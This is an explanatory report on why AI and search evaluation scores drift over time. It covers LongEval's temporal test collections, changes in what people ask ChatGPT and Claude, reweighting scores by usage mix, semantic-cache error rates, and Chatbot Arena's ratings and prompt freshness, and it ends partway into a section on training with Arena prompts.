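RACOON's system and the click-promoting baseline both use judgements from earlier months. The baseline moves a page up if users previously clicked on it for the same query. This works very well in March, one month after the training data end. By August, the latest clicks are six months old, and more of the queries and pages have probably changed. Cancellieri and colleagues found that the snapshots from June 2023 onwards shared fewer pages with the earlier ones. A live search engine would keep collecting clicks, so it would not have to rely on data this old.

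#### Neural and keyword systems

The organisers of the first edition expected neural systems to be less stable than keyword systems, because they depend more on their training data. In 2024, Alkhalifa and colleagues concluded the opposite, partly because the system with the largest drop was not neural. A single system is weak evidence, but the averages of all the published changes also suggest that neural systems are more stable. The 34 systems with a neural component fell by 24.0% on average, and the 32 without one by 26.3%. Several of these systems come from the same team and differ only slightly, so a few teams' choices could easily explain the gap.

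Exceptions are also easy to find. In 2025, two teams each submitted a system with and without a second step that reorders the first results, a common use of neural models. From March to August, one team's score fell by 17% with this step and 16% without it, and the other's fell by 19% with it and 16% without it. The difference between the two kinds of system is only a few percentage points and changes direction between editions, and it mattered less than whether a system relied on old clicks.

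### Whether the ranking of systems survives

A developer who only wants to choose the better of two systems needs their ranking to stay the same, even if scores change. In 2024, the June and August rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98, although scores fell by a quarter.

In 2023, the correlation was 0.95 between June and July but only about 0.7 between either month and September. The lower figure is probably misleading, because some systems had no valid September results and the overview ranks them last. The system that came first in July scored zero in September, presumably because of an error, and so ranks 62nd.

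For the 2025 edition, Cancellieri and colleagues report *Kendall's tau*, the share of pairs of systems that keep their order minus the share that swap places. It was 0.93 between March and May and 0.89 between March and August, so only about 5% of the pairs had swapped places after five months. But some of those swaps were among the top systems. In March, RACOON ranked above the click-promoting baseline, which ranked above RISE, and by August the order of the three had reversed. Most pairs that keep their order consist of a good system and a poor one, which can be told apart without a new test. A high correlation is therefore little help to a developer choosing between the best two or three systems.

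The scientific task had a tau of only 0.50 between the two test sets, so about a quarter of the pairs of systems swapped places. The two systems that tied for first on the 2024 queries, with an nDCG@10 of 0.161, came seventh and eighth in January 2025. The earlier test had only 99 queries, so chance may explain part of the reordering. Three versions of BM25 from one team ranked highest in January, with scores up from about 0.10 to 0.29.

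The systems whose scores change least are not usually the best. In 2024, the system with the smallest drop, 17%, had ranked third from the bottom in June, and stability had almost no correlation with quality overall. A low score has less room to fall, so a small drop doesn't show that a system gives users good results.

### An ageing system or a harder test?

The main objection to these comparisons is that one month's queries may be easier or harder than another's. If a larger share of a month's queries were vague, such as "taxes", every system would score lower even if each query still got the same results as before.

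The 2024 results look very much like this. Of the 66 systems, 62 lost between 22% and 28%, although they used different methods and two languages. If each system had become outdated in its own way, the losses should have varied more. More likely, the August test was harder for all the systems because of its queries, pages or judgements. It had nearly four times as many queries as the June test.

#### Using only the queries that recur

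Scoring the systems only on queries that occur in every snapshot can rule out different queries as the cause of a change in scores. Keller and colleagues did this in *Replicability Measures for Longitudinal Information Retrieval Evaluation* for the 2022 data, where 124 queries occur in all three months. They used BM25 and five systems that their team had entered in the 2023 edition, all on the English translations. The table compares the change in scores from June to September on those 124 queries with the change on the official test sets.

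| System | Official test sets | 124 shared queries |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, reordered by the neural model ColBERT | +11.3% | +7.8% |
| BM25, reordered by the neural model monoT5 | +11.3% | +5.1% |
| BM25 on pages with machine-written queries added | +16.9% | +14.7% |
| E5, a neural model that matches by meaning | +8.3% | +8.0% |
| Three keyword rankings combined | +8.0% | +10.5% |

The average rise shrank only from 11% to 9% on the queries shared by both months, so most of it must come from new documents, new judgements or chance, rather than new queries. Chance is a real possibility, because none of the five changes on the shared queries was statistically significant. However, Keller and colleagues treated the two months as separate samples, and a test that paired each query's scores from the two months would have been more sensitive.

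The ranking changed on the shared queries too. The system with monoT5 ranked first in June and fourth in September, behind the system with added queries, the combined ranking and E5. The scores were close in both months, so this change may also be due to chance.

The same check is possible for the 25% drop in 2024, since about 228 queries occur in both June and August. But shared queries are not typical, because queries that recur every month are likely to be popular and about lasting topics. A test limited to them leaves out the new queries, which developers know least about.

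#### New documents and new judgements

In *Evaluation of Temporal Change in IR Test Collections*, Keller and colleagues kept the shared queries and June's judgements but replaced June's pages with those from July or September, to separate the effects of changing documents from those of changing judgements. By July, the collection had lost 1% of June's pages, and 13% had changed in length. Between July and September, 35% of the pages disappeared.

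BM25's first 100 results for the same query changed between months. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, their similarity to June's results was 0.59 in July and 0.60 in September. A query's nDCG typically changed by about 0.14, roughly half of BM25's average of 0.27. Yet when the judgements were up to date as well, the average over the shared queries rose by only 0.003 from June to July. Large gains on some queries evidently cancelled large losses on others, so a stable average does not mean that each user gets results as good as before.

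Old judgements also distort this test. Nobody had judged the pages that were new in July, and nDCG normally treats an unjudged page as irrelevant, so a system loses points for finding an excellent new page.

Updating the judgements causes a different problem. Keller and colleagues' experiment illustrates it with TripClick, a collection of medical papers and searches. They split the papers into three parts by publication date and added one part at a time, along with its judgements. The queries stayed the same, but the number of judgements grew from 14,334 to 67,943. Scores rose on nDCG and on the share of relevant papers among the first ten results, but fell on *bpref*, which ignores unjudged documents. When more papers are marked as relevant, a system is more likely to have some of them in its first ten results, even if it has become no better at telling relevant papers from irrelevant ones.

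Keller and colleagues also used TREC-COVID, a collection that grew from about 51,000 papers to 191,000 over five rounds during the pandemic. By the last round, the similarity between BM25's results and its first-round results had fallen to 0.18. TREC-COVID changed far more than Qwant's snapshots did, so LongEval's results may not apply to a subject in the middle of a crisis.

#### Comparing with a fixed baseline

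The other way to answer the objection is to run a simple, unchanging baseline system on every snapshot and measure each system's lead over it. If a month is harder for every system, the baseline's score falls too. This method works even when no queries recur.

In the 2025 data, BM25's score fell by 10% from March to August and RISE's by 22%. RISE's lead over BM25 shrank from 73% to 50%, so a harder test can explain only part of its decline. The click-promoting baseline's lead fell further, from 88% to 47%, and RACOON's fell from 94% to 45%. This fits the explanation that old clicks become less useful.

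But whether a system appears to improve or worsen depends on the baseline. Between June and September, the lead of the French T5 system from 2022 grew from 6% to 8% over French BM25 but fell from 40% to 27% over English BM25. The choice of BM25 system also matters, because the scores of three teams' BM25 systems rose by 27%, 34% and about 185% between the two scientific tests.

Cancellieri and colleagues also compared each system with all the others, query by query. In this comparison, the click-promoting baseline was notably stable and was the best system in August, even though its lead over BM25 had almost halved. Many of the other systems' leads over BM25 had also shrunk.

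A corrected score shows whether a system has kept its advantage over another, which helps developers decide whether to replace it. But users experience only the uncorrected quality. If August's queries really were harder, people searching that month got worse results, and a developer who had promised them June's score would have been wrong even though the system had not changed.

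## How the mix of ChatGPT and Claude requests has changed

LongEval's scores alone could not show how much of a drop came from a harder mix of queries. A developer can calculate this if they know what share of requests falls into each category and how accurate the system is in each. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures on what people ask ChatGPT and Claude, and OpenAI's go back to 2024.

### How OpenAI sorts messages that nobody reads

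*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. After a program removed personal details, a language model, GPT-5 mini, put each message into one of 24 categories, such as translation or computer programming. The researchers grouped the categories into seven topics. They never saw the text of any message.

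The model also received up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation, because many messages mean little on their own. In an example invented by Chatterji and colleagues, a user writes "10 more" after asking for three cultural activities to do with teenagers.

The topic *seeking information* covers facts that should be the same for every user, such as the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon. It is easy to confuse with *practical guidance*, which covers advice that depends on the user, such as a training plan based on a runner's goals and fitness.

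The sample leaves out business and school accounts, people who use ChatGPT without logging in, users who give their age as under 18, and anyone who has opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. It also leaves out deleted conversations. People may well delete sensitive conversations more often, so the figures could understate sensitive topics.

To check the model's labels, human annotators sorted 149 messages from WildChat, the public collection of chatbot conversations, by topic. *Cohen's kappa* measures agreement between two sets of labels. It is 0 if they match only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always match. The model's labels had a kappa of 0.56 with the annotators' most common choice. If chance alone would match a quarter of the labels, about two thirds of them matched. The annotators agreed even less with one another, at 0.47, so the boundaries between topics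 are partly a matter of opinion. Most of the model's errors confused seeking information with practical guidance, and it assigned too few messages to the first and too many to the second.

### Less writing and more questions of fact

Between July 2024 and the middle of 2025, writing fell from 36% of ChatGPT messages to 24%, and seeking information rose from 14% to 24%. Technical help, which includes programming, calculation and data analysis, fell from 12% to about 5%. Practical guidance stayed at roughly 29%. Messages that involved images or other media grew from 2% to just over 7%, and spiked in April 2025 after OpenAI released a new image generator.

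Requests for writing and technical help increased even as their shares of traffic fell. Consumer traffic grew from 451 million messages a day in June 2024 to 2,627 million a year later, so writing requests almost quadrupled, to around 630 million a day, and requests for technical help more than doubled. Some programmers had probably also left the sample while still using OpenAI's services. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programming moved to coding agents and to the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to the model.

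The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% over the same year. People who had signed up earlier changed their habits in much the same way, so new users were not the main reason for the rise. A developer who tested only what newcomers ask would have missed most of this shift.

OpenAI now publishes monthly shares in a series called Signals. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026), it uses the same classification prompts as the 2025 study, but the two disagree about how fast information seeking grew:

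| Topic and source | July 2024 | June 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, Chatterji and colleagues | 36% | 24% | |
| Writing, Signals | 34.1% | 25.7% | 21.4% |
| Seeking information, Chatterji and colleagues | 14% | 24% | |
| Seeking information, Signals | 16.7% | 18.3% | 20.2% |

Sampling error is much too small to explain the gap. The 2025 study had about 80,000 conversations a month, which gives a share of 20% a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. The studies also sample differently. Chatterji and colleagues took one message per conversation, which could overrepresent short conversations relative to their share of all messages. If factual questions tend to come in short conversations, the 2025 study should show a larger share of them than Signals does. It did in June 2025, but in July 2024 it showed a smaller share, so conversation length can't be the whole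 explanation unless it changed a lot during the year.

OpenAI warns in *Signals individual data* (2026) that the Signals data probably underrepresent business and technical uses, because they exclude company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

### What Anthropic measures

Anthropic's Economic Index sorts requests mainly by the jobs and tasks they resemble. Its method has changed from edition to edition. For the January 2026 edition, *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), Claude answered set questions about anonymised transcripts, including whether the request was for work, study or personal use and whether Claude had succeeded. The March edition, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), used conversations from 5 to 12 February.

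With the June edition, Anthropic (2026) switched from one-week samples to continuous sampling, which reveals regular cycles. Personal use rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. People ask for recipes 2.3 times as often at 6 p.m. as on average, and requests for sleep advice peak at about 5 a.m. On 14 April, the day before the US tax filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and by 16 April they had dropped sharply. The one-week sample from February could not have contained that peak, and a test set from the same February week would have few tax questions, although wrong answers about tax can be expensive.

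Continuous sampling also makes the June figures harder to compare with the earlier ones. The June edition uses a new classifier for what each conversation produces, such as an explanation (17%) or a document (15%). It also reports ordinary chats together with Cowork, a product in which Claude can work by itself for hours. An apparent change between editions may therefore come from the method or the range of products instead of a change in how people use Claude.

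The most common tasks have become a smaller share of requests at both companies. NeuronFeed reports from the March edition that the ten most common tasks made up 19% of traffic on Claude's website, down from 24% in November 2025, as personal questions about sports, products and home maintenance increased. Across 74 countries in OpenAI's data, the ten most common work activities fell from an average of 56.0% of a country's work messages in early 2025 to 51.1% in the third quarter of 2026. A test set limited to the most common tasks therefore covers less of the traffic than it used to.

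In September 2025 Anthropic reported that coding made up 36% of its Claude sample. Chatterji and colleagues found that programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, and they attribute the gap partly to differences between the two companies' users.

### Reweighting a test score

The reweighting from the first section can be written as a formula, summed over all categories:

score = Σ share × accuracy.

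The table applies this to the ChatGPT shares from the 2025 study. The accuracies are invented, and the last two columns give each category's contribution to the score in percentage points.

| Category | Share, mid-2024 | Share, mid-2025 | Accuracy | Points, 2024 | Points, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36% | 24% | 95% | 34.20 | 22.80 |
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% | 90% | 26.10 | 26.10 |
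| Seeking information | 14% | 24% | 80% | 11.20 | 19.20 |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% | 70% | 8.40 | 3.50 |
| Other | 9% | 18% | 85% | 7.65 | 15.30 |
| All | 100% | 100% | | 87.55 | 86.90 |

Nearly a fifth of the traffic has moved from one category to another, but the score falls only from 87.6% to 86.9% because the shifts partly offset each other. Suppose that, of the 12 percentage points writing lost, 10 went to seeking information and two to "other", and that all seven points technical help lost went to "other". The first shift lowers the score by 1.5 points, because accuracy is 15 points lower for seeking information than for writing. The second lowers it by another 0.2. The third raises it by 1.05, because accuracy is 15 points higher for "other" than for technical help. The net change is −0.65 points.

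A change this small depends on which usage data the developer trusts. If the Signals shares replace the table's two writing shares and two information shares, and "other" is adjusted to keep the total at 100%, the score rises from 87.2% to 87.4%. So the developer cannot tell from these data whether the mix of topics became harder or easier.

The difference between products is much larger than the change over a year. If technical help made up 36% of the traffic, as coding did in Anthropic's sample, and the other categories kept their relative sizes from mid-2025, the same system would score 81.4%, or 5.5 points lower. A company that builds on a chatbot can't assume the published score holds for its own customers.

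### The most that a changed mix can do

A developer who doesn't know the accuracies can still limit the effect of a shift. The *total variation distance* between two mixes is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares. It is 0 if the mixes are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. For the ChatGPT shares it is

½ × (12 + 0 + 10 + 7 + 9) = 19 percentage points, or 0.19.

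This is the amount of traffic that moved. The shrinking categories lost 19 points in total, and the growing ones gained the same amount. The change in score therefore equals

0.19 × (average accuracy of the growing categories − average accuracy of the shrinking ones),

with each category counting by how much it grew or shrank. Here the averages are 82.4% and 85.8%, which gives −0.65 points again. Neither average can be higher than the best accuracy in the table or lower than the worst, so

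change in score ≤ total variation distance × (best accuracy − worst accuracy).

With accuracies between 70% and 95%, the change in mix can move the overall score by at most 0.19 × 25, or 4.75 points, in either direction. The score would fall by that much only if all the traffic that moved had gone from writing to technical help. The actual change was about a seventh of that, because both easy and hard categories shrank.

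Chatterji and colleagues used a model to judge from each ChatGPT user's next message whether they seemed satisfied. Among users with a clear reaction, the satisfied share rose from about 75% in late 2024 to slightly over 80% in July 2025. By the same reasoning, this rise could mean that people became happier with the answers, or only that they moved to topics where ChatGPT does well.

The ratio was highest for self-expression, such as small talk and personal reflection, at a little over 7 (88% satisfied). It was lowest for images and other media, at 1.7 (63%), followed by technical help, at 2.7 (73%). The other topics were therefore between 73% and 88%. Even if writing was at the bottom of that range and every growing topic except media was at the top, the year's shift in topics would have raised satisfaction by only about 1.5 points. Something else, perhaps better models, must explain the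 other 3.5 points.

That calculation assumes that users react equally often in every topic. The satisfaction labels also agree poorly with human judgement, with a kappa of 0.14, though they are somewhat related to what users report. After a thumbs-up, the model was 9.5 times as likely to label the next message satisfied as dissatisfied.

### When a shift matters much more

As with the health searches of 2020, an average can hide a large increase in one type of failure. Suppose a serious error, such as an invented court case, occurs only in answers to factual questions, and at a constant rate. When information-seeking messages grow from 14% to 24% of the total, that error becomes 71% more frequent per message, whatever happens to the average score. Because total traffic also grew, there would be ten times as many of these errors each day.

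Suppose a chatbot handles 40% of media requests correctly and 90% of all others. As media requests grew from 2% to 7% of ChatGPT's messages, the overall score would have fallen from 89.0% to 86.5%, but the number of failed media requests would have risen about twentyfold because total traffic also grew. New features can increase the share of media requests quickly. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share rose again after the company released a new image model in April 2026, reaching 7.8% of messages worldwide and more than a tenth in Brazil and Colombia. Because the company chooses the release date, it can test more media requests beforehand instead of waiting for their share to change.

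The formula also assumes that the kinds of requests within each category stay the same. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, has the same main title as the 2025 study and uses the same 24 categories. It points out how broad each topic is. "Seeking information" includes celebrity trivia, legal questions and the meaning of symptoms, and "practical guidance" doesn't separate medical questions from religious ones.

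Suppose half of the factual questions are trivia, which the system answers with 95% accuracy, and half are legal or medical, which it answers with 65% accuracy. Together they give the 80% in the table. If the legal and medical questions grow to four fifths of the category while each topic's share of requests stays the same, the category's accuracy drops to 71% and the overall score falls by 2.2 points. That is more than three times the effect of the whole year's shift between topics.

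Longer tasks can cause the same problem. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* gives the January edition's success rates for requests through Anthropic's API. Claude succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% of those that would take more than five hours. If a company's programmers start handing over longer jobs, the success rate can fall even though every request still counts as programming. Claude itself judged success from the transcripts, so an independent check might find a different gap.

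ChatGPT's users have also changed. By June 2026, more than half of its active users mainly wrote in a language other than English, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English* (2026). OpenAI counts each user under the language they use most often, according to its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, and these users' share of messages may differ from their share of users. If a system answers less accurately in Uzbek than in English, reweighting an evaluation by topic alone misses the effect of these new users.

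### Weighting individual prompts

Developers usually apply the shares by giving each test prompt an *importance weight*, which is its category's share of current traffic divided by its share of the test set. A prompt from a category that has doubled counts twice. Suppose a developer built a test set of 1,000 prompts with the mix of mid-2024 and now wants a score for mid-2025:

| Category | Test prompts | Weight of each |
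|---|---|---|
| Writing | 360 | 0.67 |
| Practical guidance | 290 | 1.00 |
| Seeking information | 140 | 1.71 |
| Technical help | 120 | 0.42 |
| Other | 90 | 2.00 |

The weighted score is the sum of the weights of the correctly answered prompts divided by the sum of all the weights, and it is the same 86.9% as before. But it is less certain than an ordinary average, because it leans more heavily on some prompts. The *effective sample size* expresses this loss:

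effective sample size = (Σ*w*)² ÷ Σ*w*²

Here *w* is the weight of a prompt. If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size equals the number of prompts. In the example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 1,242, so the effective sample size is 1,000² ÷ 1,242, or about 805. The score is roughly as reliable as one from 805 equally weighted prompts, with a margin of error of 2.3 percentage points instead of 2.1. Both margins are several times the 0.65-point change caused by the shift, so a developer who compared two separate tests of this size would probably not notice the change.

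The loss is greater when the test set has few prompts from a category. If only 20 of the 1,000 prompts were factual questions and such questions now made up 24% of traffic, each of the 20 would have a weight of 12, and the effective sample size would drop to about 290. One wrong answer among the 20 would lower the overall score by 1.2 points.

Public collections of conversations can be just as uneven. *ShareChat* (2025) analyzes 142,014 conversations with five chatbots, of which 101,989 are with ChatGPT and only 946 with Claude. If a developer wanted all five chatbots to count equally, each Claude conversation would need 108 times the weight of a ChatGPT one. This weighting would reduce the effective sample size to about 18,800 conversations, or 13% of the total.

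### Prompts that no test contains

Weighting by category is a substitute for weighting each prompt separately, which would be more exact. A prompt's weight would be its share of current traffic divided by its share of the test set. For a prompt that isn't in the test set, this means dividing by zero, and there is also no test result to weight. A test prompt that nobody sends any more gets a weight of zero and drops out of the score.

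Exact weights would work for a search engine's popular queries, but they would apply to almost no chatbot prompts, because long prompts, like those in the SemanticALLI study, rarely recur word for word.

Weighting by category avoids the problem by assuming that the system answers new prompts as well as it answered old ones of the same kind. If accuracy on old factual questions was 80%, the developer assumes 80% for today's factual questions too. This assumption can be badly wrong. The best system that Lewis and colleagues tested scored less than half as well on entirely new questions as on repeated ones, and a category such as "seeking information" would have included both.

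Narrower categories make the assumption safer, but they need more data. Dividing prompts into 24 categories and 50 languages would create 1,200 combinations, more than there are prompts in the example test set. Usage data have the same limit. When Signals sampled 100,000 messages a month, OpenAI's *Data Dictionary* warned that finer breakdowns were more variable because they rested on fewer messages. By September 2026 the sample had grown to a million.

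The developer can also check the assumption by sampling new prompts from one category and having people grade the answers. A hundred factual questions would be enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 80% to 60%, but not to 77%, because the margin of error is about eight points. OpenAI and Anthropic publish each category's share of messages but not the messages themselves. This protects users, but it means outsiders can reweight a score without being able to check whether the prompts within a category have changed.

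### What public benchmarks leave out

Many public benchmarks, such as Chatterji and colleagues' example, the widely used knowledge test Massive Multitask Language Understanding, are sets of questions with known answers. Such tests suit requests that have the same right answer for everyone. We can roughly estimate how common those requests are from Chatterji and colleagues' figures. Seeking information made up 24% of messages in mid-2025. Over the whole sample, calculations made up another 3%, and requests for teaching, such as "How do black holes work?", about 10%.

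Even if a benchmark covered all three perfectly, it would represent only about 37% of what people send to ChatGPT. The limits from the first section apply here, with untested requests in place of new ones. A chatbot that scores 95% on the benchmark could be right on anywhere from 35% to 98% of all requests. Reweighting the benchmark's prompts can't narrow that range, because none of them come from the other 63%.

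Much of the remainder is hard to score with an answer key. In about two thirds of writing requests, users ask ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change text they supply, and several versions could be equally good. Practical guidance depends on the person, so a training plan that suits one runner may injure another. To test how well a system handles these requests, a developer needs realistic texts and user circumstances, as well as people or programs to judge the results.

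The same improvement on a coding benchmark can matter much more to one company's users than to another's. Programming is only 4.2% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans, so a 10-point improvement on programming would raise an overall score weighted by usage by about 0.4 points. With the 36% share in Anthropic's sample, it would raise the score by 3.6 points.

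## Chatbot Arena: a leaderboard fed by live prompts

An answer key works for only about 37% of what people send to ChatGPT, and a fixed set of questions goes out of date when users start asking about something new. Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, avoids both problems by having visitors write the prompts and judge the answers. LMSYS, a group of researchers from several universities, started the site, which later became LMArena and is now called Arena. LMArena (2026) reported more than 5 million users and 60 million conversations a month.

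### From votes to ratings

A visitor types a prompt and sees two answers, labelled A and B, from models the site has chosen. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting that A is better, B is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. The site names the models only after the vote. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out, this keeps people from judging a model by its reputation.

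A simple win rate would flatter a model that had faced weak opponents. The Arena instead uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, a method also used to rank players in games and sports. It gives each model a strength *β*, such that

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(*β*_B − *β*_A)).

A program looks for the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. Two models don't have to meet, because opponents they have in common connect them. The published rating is *R* = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × *β*, according to Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. In terms of ratings, the formula becomes

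probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)).

In the week of 9 to 15 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text ranking with 1526 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was fourth with 1507, as ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reported. Leaving ties aside, a 19-point gap means voters should prefer Gemini's answer over Claude's 52.7% of the time, calculated as 1 / (1 + 10^(−19/400)). Against the model in 24th place, 41 points behind Gemini, the expected rate is still only 56%.

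Differences this small can also come from chance. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names, and the two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points.

### Why live prompts were expected to stay fresh

In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) presented the site as an alternative to fixed tests, which can become *contaminated* when their questions end up in the data used to train the models being tested. A model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out. A prompt written today cannot have been in the training data of a model finished last month, unless somebody had already written much the same thing.

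Live prompts also change as users' questions change. People can ask about a new film on the day it comes out, and nobody has to update an answer key when a new pope takes office. The site relies on voters to notice outdated answers, and they may miss them. Using some 240,000 votes from the site's first months, Chiang and colleagues found that the votes agreed well with those of expert raters.

### How many prompts repeat

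Several of *The Leaderboard Illusion*'s contributors work at Cohere, whose models take part in the Arena, so Singh and colleagues could examine the prompts that the site had sent to those models. They analysed 197,217 single-turn conversations from November 2024 to April 2025, excluding February. Removing duplicates within each month shrank the log by 20.1% on average, and by 26.5% in March. About four fifths of a month's prompts were therefore first occurrences within that month, compared with about a quarter of the submissions in AltaVista's 43-day log.

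Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting near-duplicates. The share of January's prompts that repeated December's would be the same only if both months had the same number of prompts and each match paired one prompt with one other.

These rates come from Cohere's log, and Cohere received only part of the site's traffic, about 6% with one test model and 19% with three. As with AOL's sample, duplicates were probably more common on the full site. Cohere was testing unreleased models in March, so some of that month's peak may come from a larger sample. The log could also overstate duplicates, because the same prompt would have reached it twice if the Arena paired two Cohere models.

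LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that many first-time visitors type a greeting such as "hello", and that the site had begun to remove heavily repeated prompts so that they would not distort the ranking. The share of votes that depend on repeated prompts is therefore lower than the 20% in the log, which measures what users send.

LMArena, which operates Chatbot Arena, reports in *How Many User Prompts are New?* that roughly 75% of each day's prompts were fresh, meaning that no earlier prompt was similar enough to count as a match. It based the count on 355,575 comparisons from May to December 2024. Many of the duplicates were greetings, prompts used to test a chatbot, or the same prompt sent repeatedly by one user.

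The share of fresh prompts fell at first because the record started empty, then levelled off at 70% to 80%. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination*, a later copy of the post, treats this as the long-run rate, but a slow decline could easily look flat over eight months. If the growth law from the AltaVista section applies with an exponent of 0.95, the rate would have been 78% when the record was half as long and 75% at the end, a difference that daily variation could hide. It would drop to 58% with a record 170 times as long as the full one, roughly one month of the traffic that LMArena reported in 2026.

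### Novelty when nobody types the same thing twice

Exact matching is a poor way to count new chatbot prompts because long prompts rarely repeat word for word. If a prompt has ten places where the writer could just as well have used one other word, it has 2^10, or 1,024, possible wordings. A second person with the same request then has about one chance in a thousand of typing the same string. The repeats found by exact matching would mostly be greetings and copied text, and nearly every detailed request would count as new.

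The alternative is to compare meanings with an *embedding model*, like the one that Zhang and colleagues used to turn Bing queries into lists of numbers. The *cosine similarity* of two lists *a* and *b* is

Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / √(Σ *a*ᵢ² × Σ *b*ᵢ²).

The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers is 1 if the lists point in the same direction. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. The analyst then has to choose a threshold above which two prompts count as the same.

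| Prompts | Compared with | Matching rule | Share with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, December 2024 | January 2025 | Identical text | 7.3% |
| Arena, December 2024 | January 2025 | Similarity above 0.95 | 9% |
| Arena, May to December 2024 | All earlier prompts | Similarity of 0.7 | about 25% |
| WildChat, second half | First half | Similarity above 0.8 | 40% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, second half | First half | Similarity above 0.8 | 68% |

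The first three rows come from Singh and colleagues and from LMArena, and the last two from Cheema and colleagues, whose counts appeared in the first section. A threshold of 0.7 matched only a quarter of the Arena's prompts, while a threshold of 0.8 matched two thirds of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which the same organisation had collected, even though the lower threshold should produce more matches. The logs differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the embedding models, because one model may score a pair of prompts at 0.8 and another may score the same pair at 0.6. A novelty rate "at 0.7" therefore means little unless the analyst also names the embedding model.

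#### Evidence from semantic caches

A *semantic cache* stores a chatbot's answers and reuses one when a new prompt is similar enough to an old one. As with search caches, its hit rate is roughly 100% minus the novelty rate. But it can wrongly return the answer to a different question, so the hit rate is useful only together with an error rate.

Cheema and colleagues measured hits on real conversations but errors on a separate set of question pairs, because chat logs have no labels showing which prompts could share an answer. They report a 3% error rate even under ideal conditions. They consider this too high for a commercial system, which they say usually needs at least 99% of reused answers to be right. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, 680 of every 1,000 prompts would get a stored answer, and about 20 of those answers would be wrong if the 3% rate applied there too. The true number of wrong answers could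 be quite different, because ordinary prompts are less tidy than the labelled questions and the threshold may not have been the same.

*Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) reports a hit rate of 60.4% with a threshold that its program chose. The matched prompts had an average similarity of 0.81. When the threshold was so loose that every prompt counted as a match, the average was still 0.69. So with that embedding model, a typical prompt has a neighbour at about 0.7 whether or not the two mean the same thing. A 0.7 threshold would probably count about half of all prompts as repeats.

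Raising the threshold does not remove all the errors. In *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026), a fixed threshold of 0.97 still produced an error rate above the 1% target on a set of search queries. The right threshold also depends on the subject. *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* (2025) suggests that a developer can lower it by up to 0.10 for general conversation but only 0.05 for programming, where prompts with different meanings lie closer together.

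Changing queries make these errors harder to monitor. The cache can check its matches only on queries that it passes to the language model, because only those receive a fresh answer. It cannot check the queries it answers from storage, which are the ones it might get wrong. An error rate measured last month may no longer hold when users ask different things. Surplus, the 2026 design, keeps an estimate of the errors made so far and tightens the threshold when they exceed the allowance. An analyst who uses similarity to count new prompts has the same problem and must check a sample of matches by hand from time to time, as Zhang and colleagues did for Bing.

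### Same models, different prompts

Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. Russian alone grew from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. The language figures for the months after August 2024 come from a much smaller sample, which contains only comparisons involving Cohere's models. Singh and colleagues also cite an analysis by Arena's operators that found a growing share of mathematics, programming and longer conversations.

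Some of the change in prompts comes from the site itself. Chinese prompts made up 5% to 7% of the total in 2023 and 16.4% in March 2024, when the Arena introduced a ranking for Chinese. By January 2025 the share had fallen to 6.2%. The new ranking may have changed what users sent, as with Twitter's Trending Topics. LMArena (2025) compared prompts from before and after a redesign of the site in May 2025.

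A shift like this can change a rating even if neither model changes. Suppose model A wins 60% of its comparisons with model B in English and 40% in other languages. With the language mix of April 2023, A wins 55.2% overall, for a lead of 36 rating points. With the mix of January 2025, it wins 51.3% and leads by 9 points. If English fell below half of the prompts, B would move ahead.

The Arena adds new votes to old ones, so the published rating reflects both past and present prompts. This does little harm if every model keeps taking part, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped receiving prompts, although the operators publicly listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a rating based mostly on the prompts of its own time. If B had left the site in 2023, its rating would not show that it is now nearly as good as A.

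Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 comparisons among four models while the prompts shifted from one kind of task to another. Retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking. The effect on Chatbot Arena itself may be much smaller, because the simulated models' relative performance changed sharply between tasks. One model beat another 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second.

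### Training on the Arena's prompts

Fresh prompts protect a test from contamination only if model developers can't predict them. A company that runs its own model for the Arena receives every prompt sent to that model, and Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI have each received about a fifth of all prompts. The researchers expected a developer with last month's prompts to do better on next month's.

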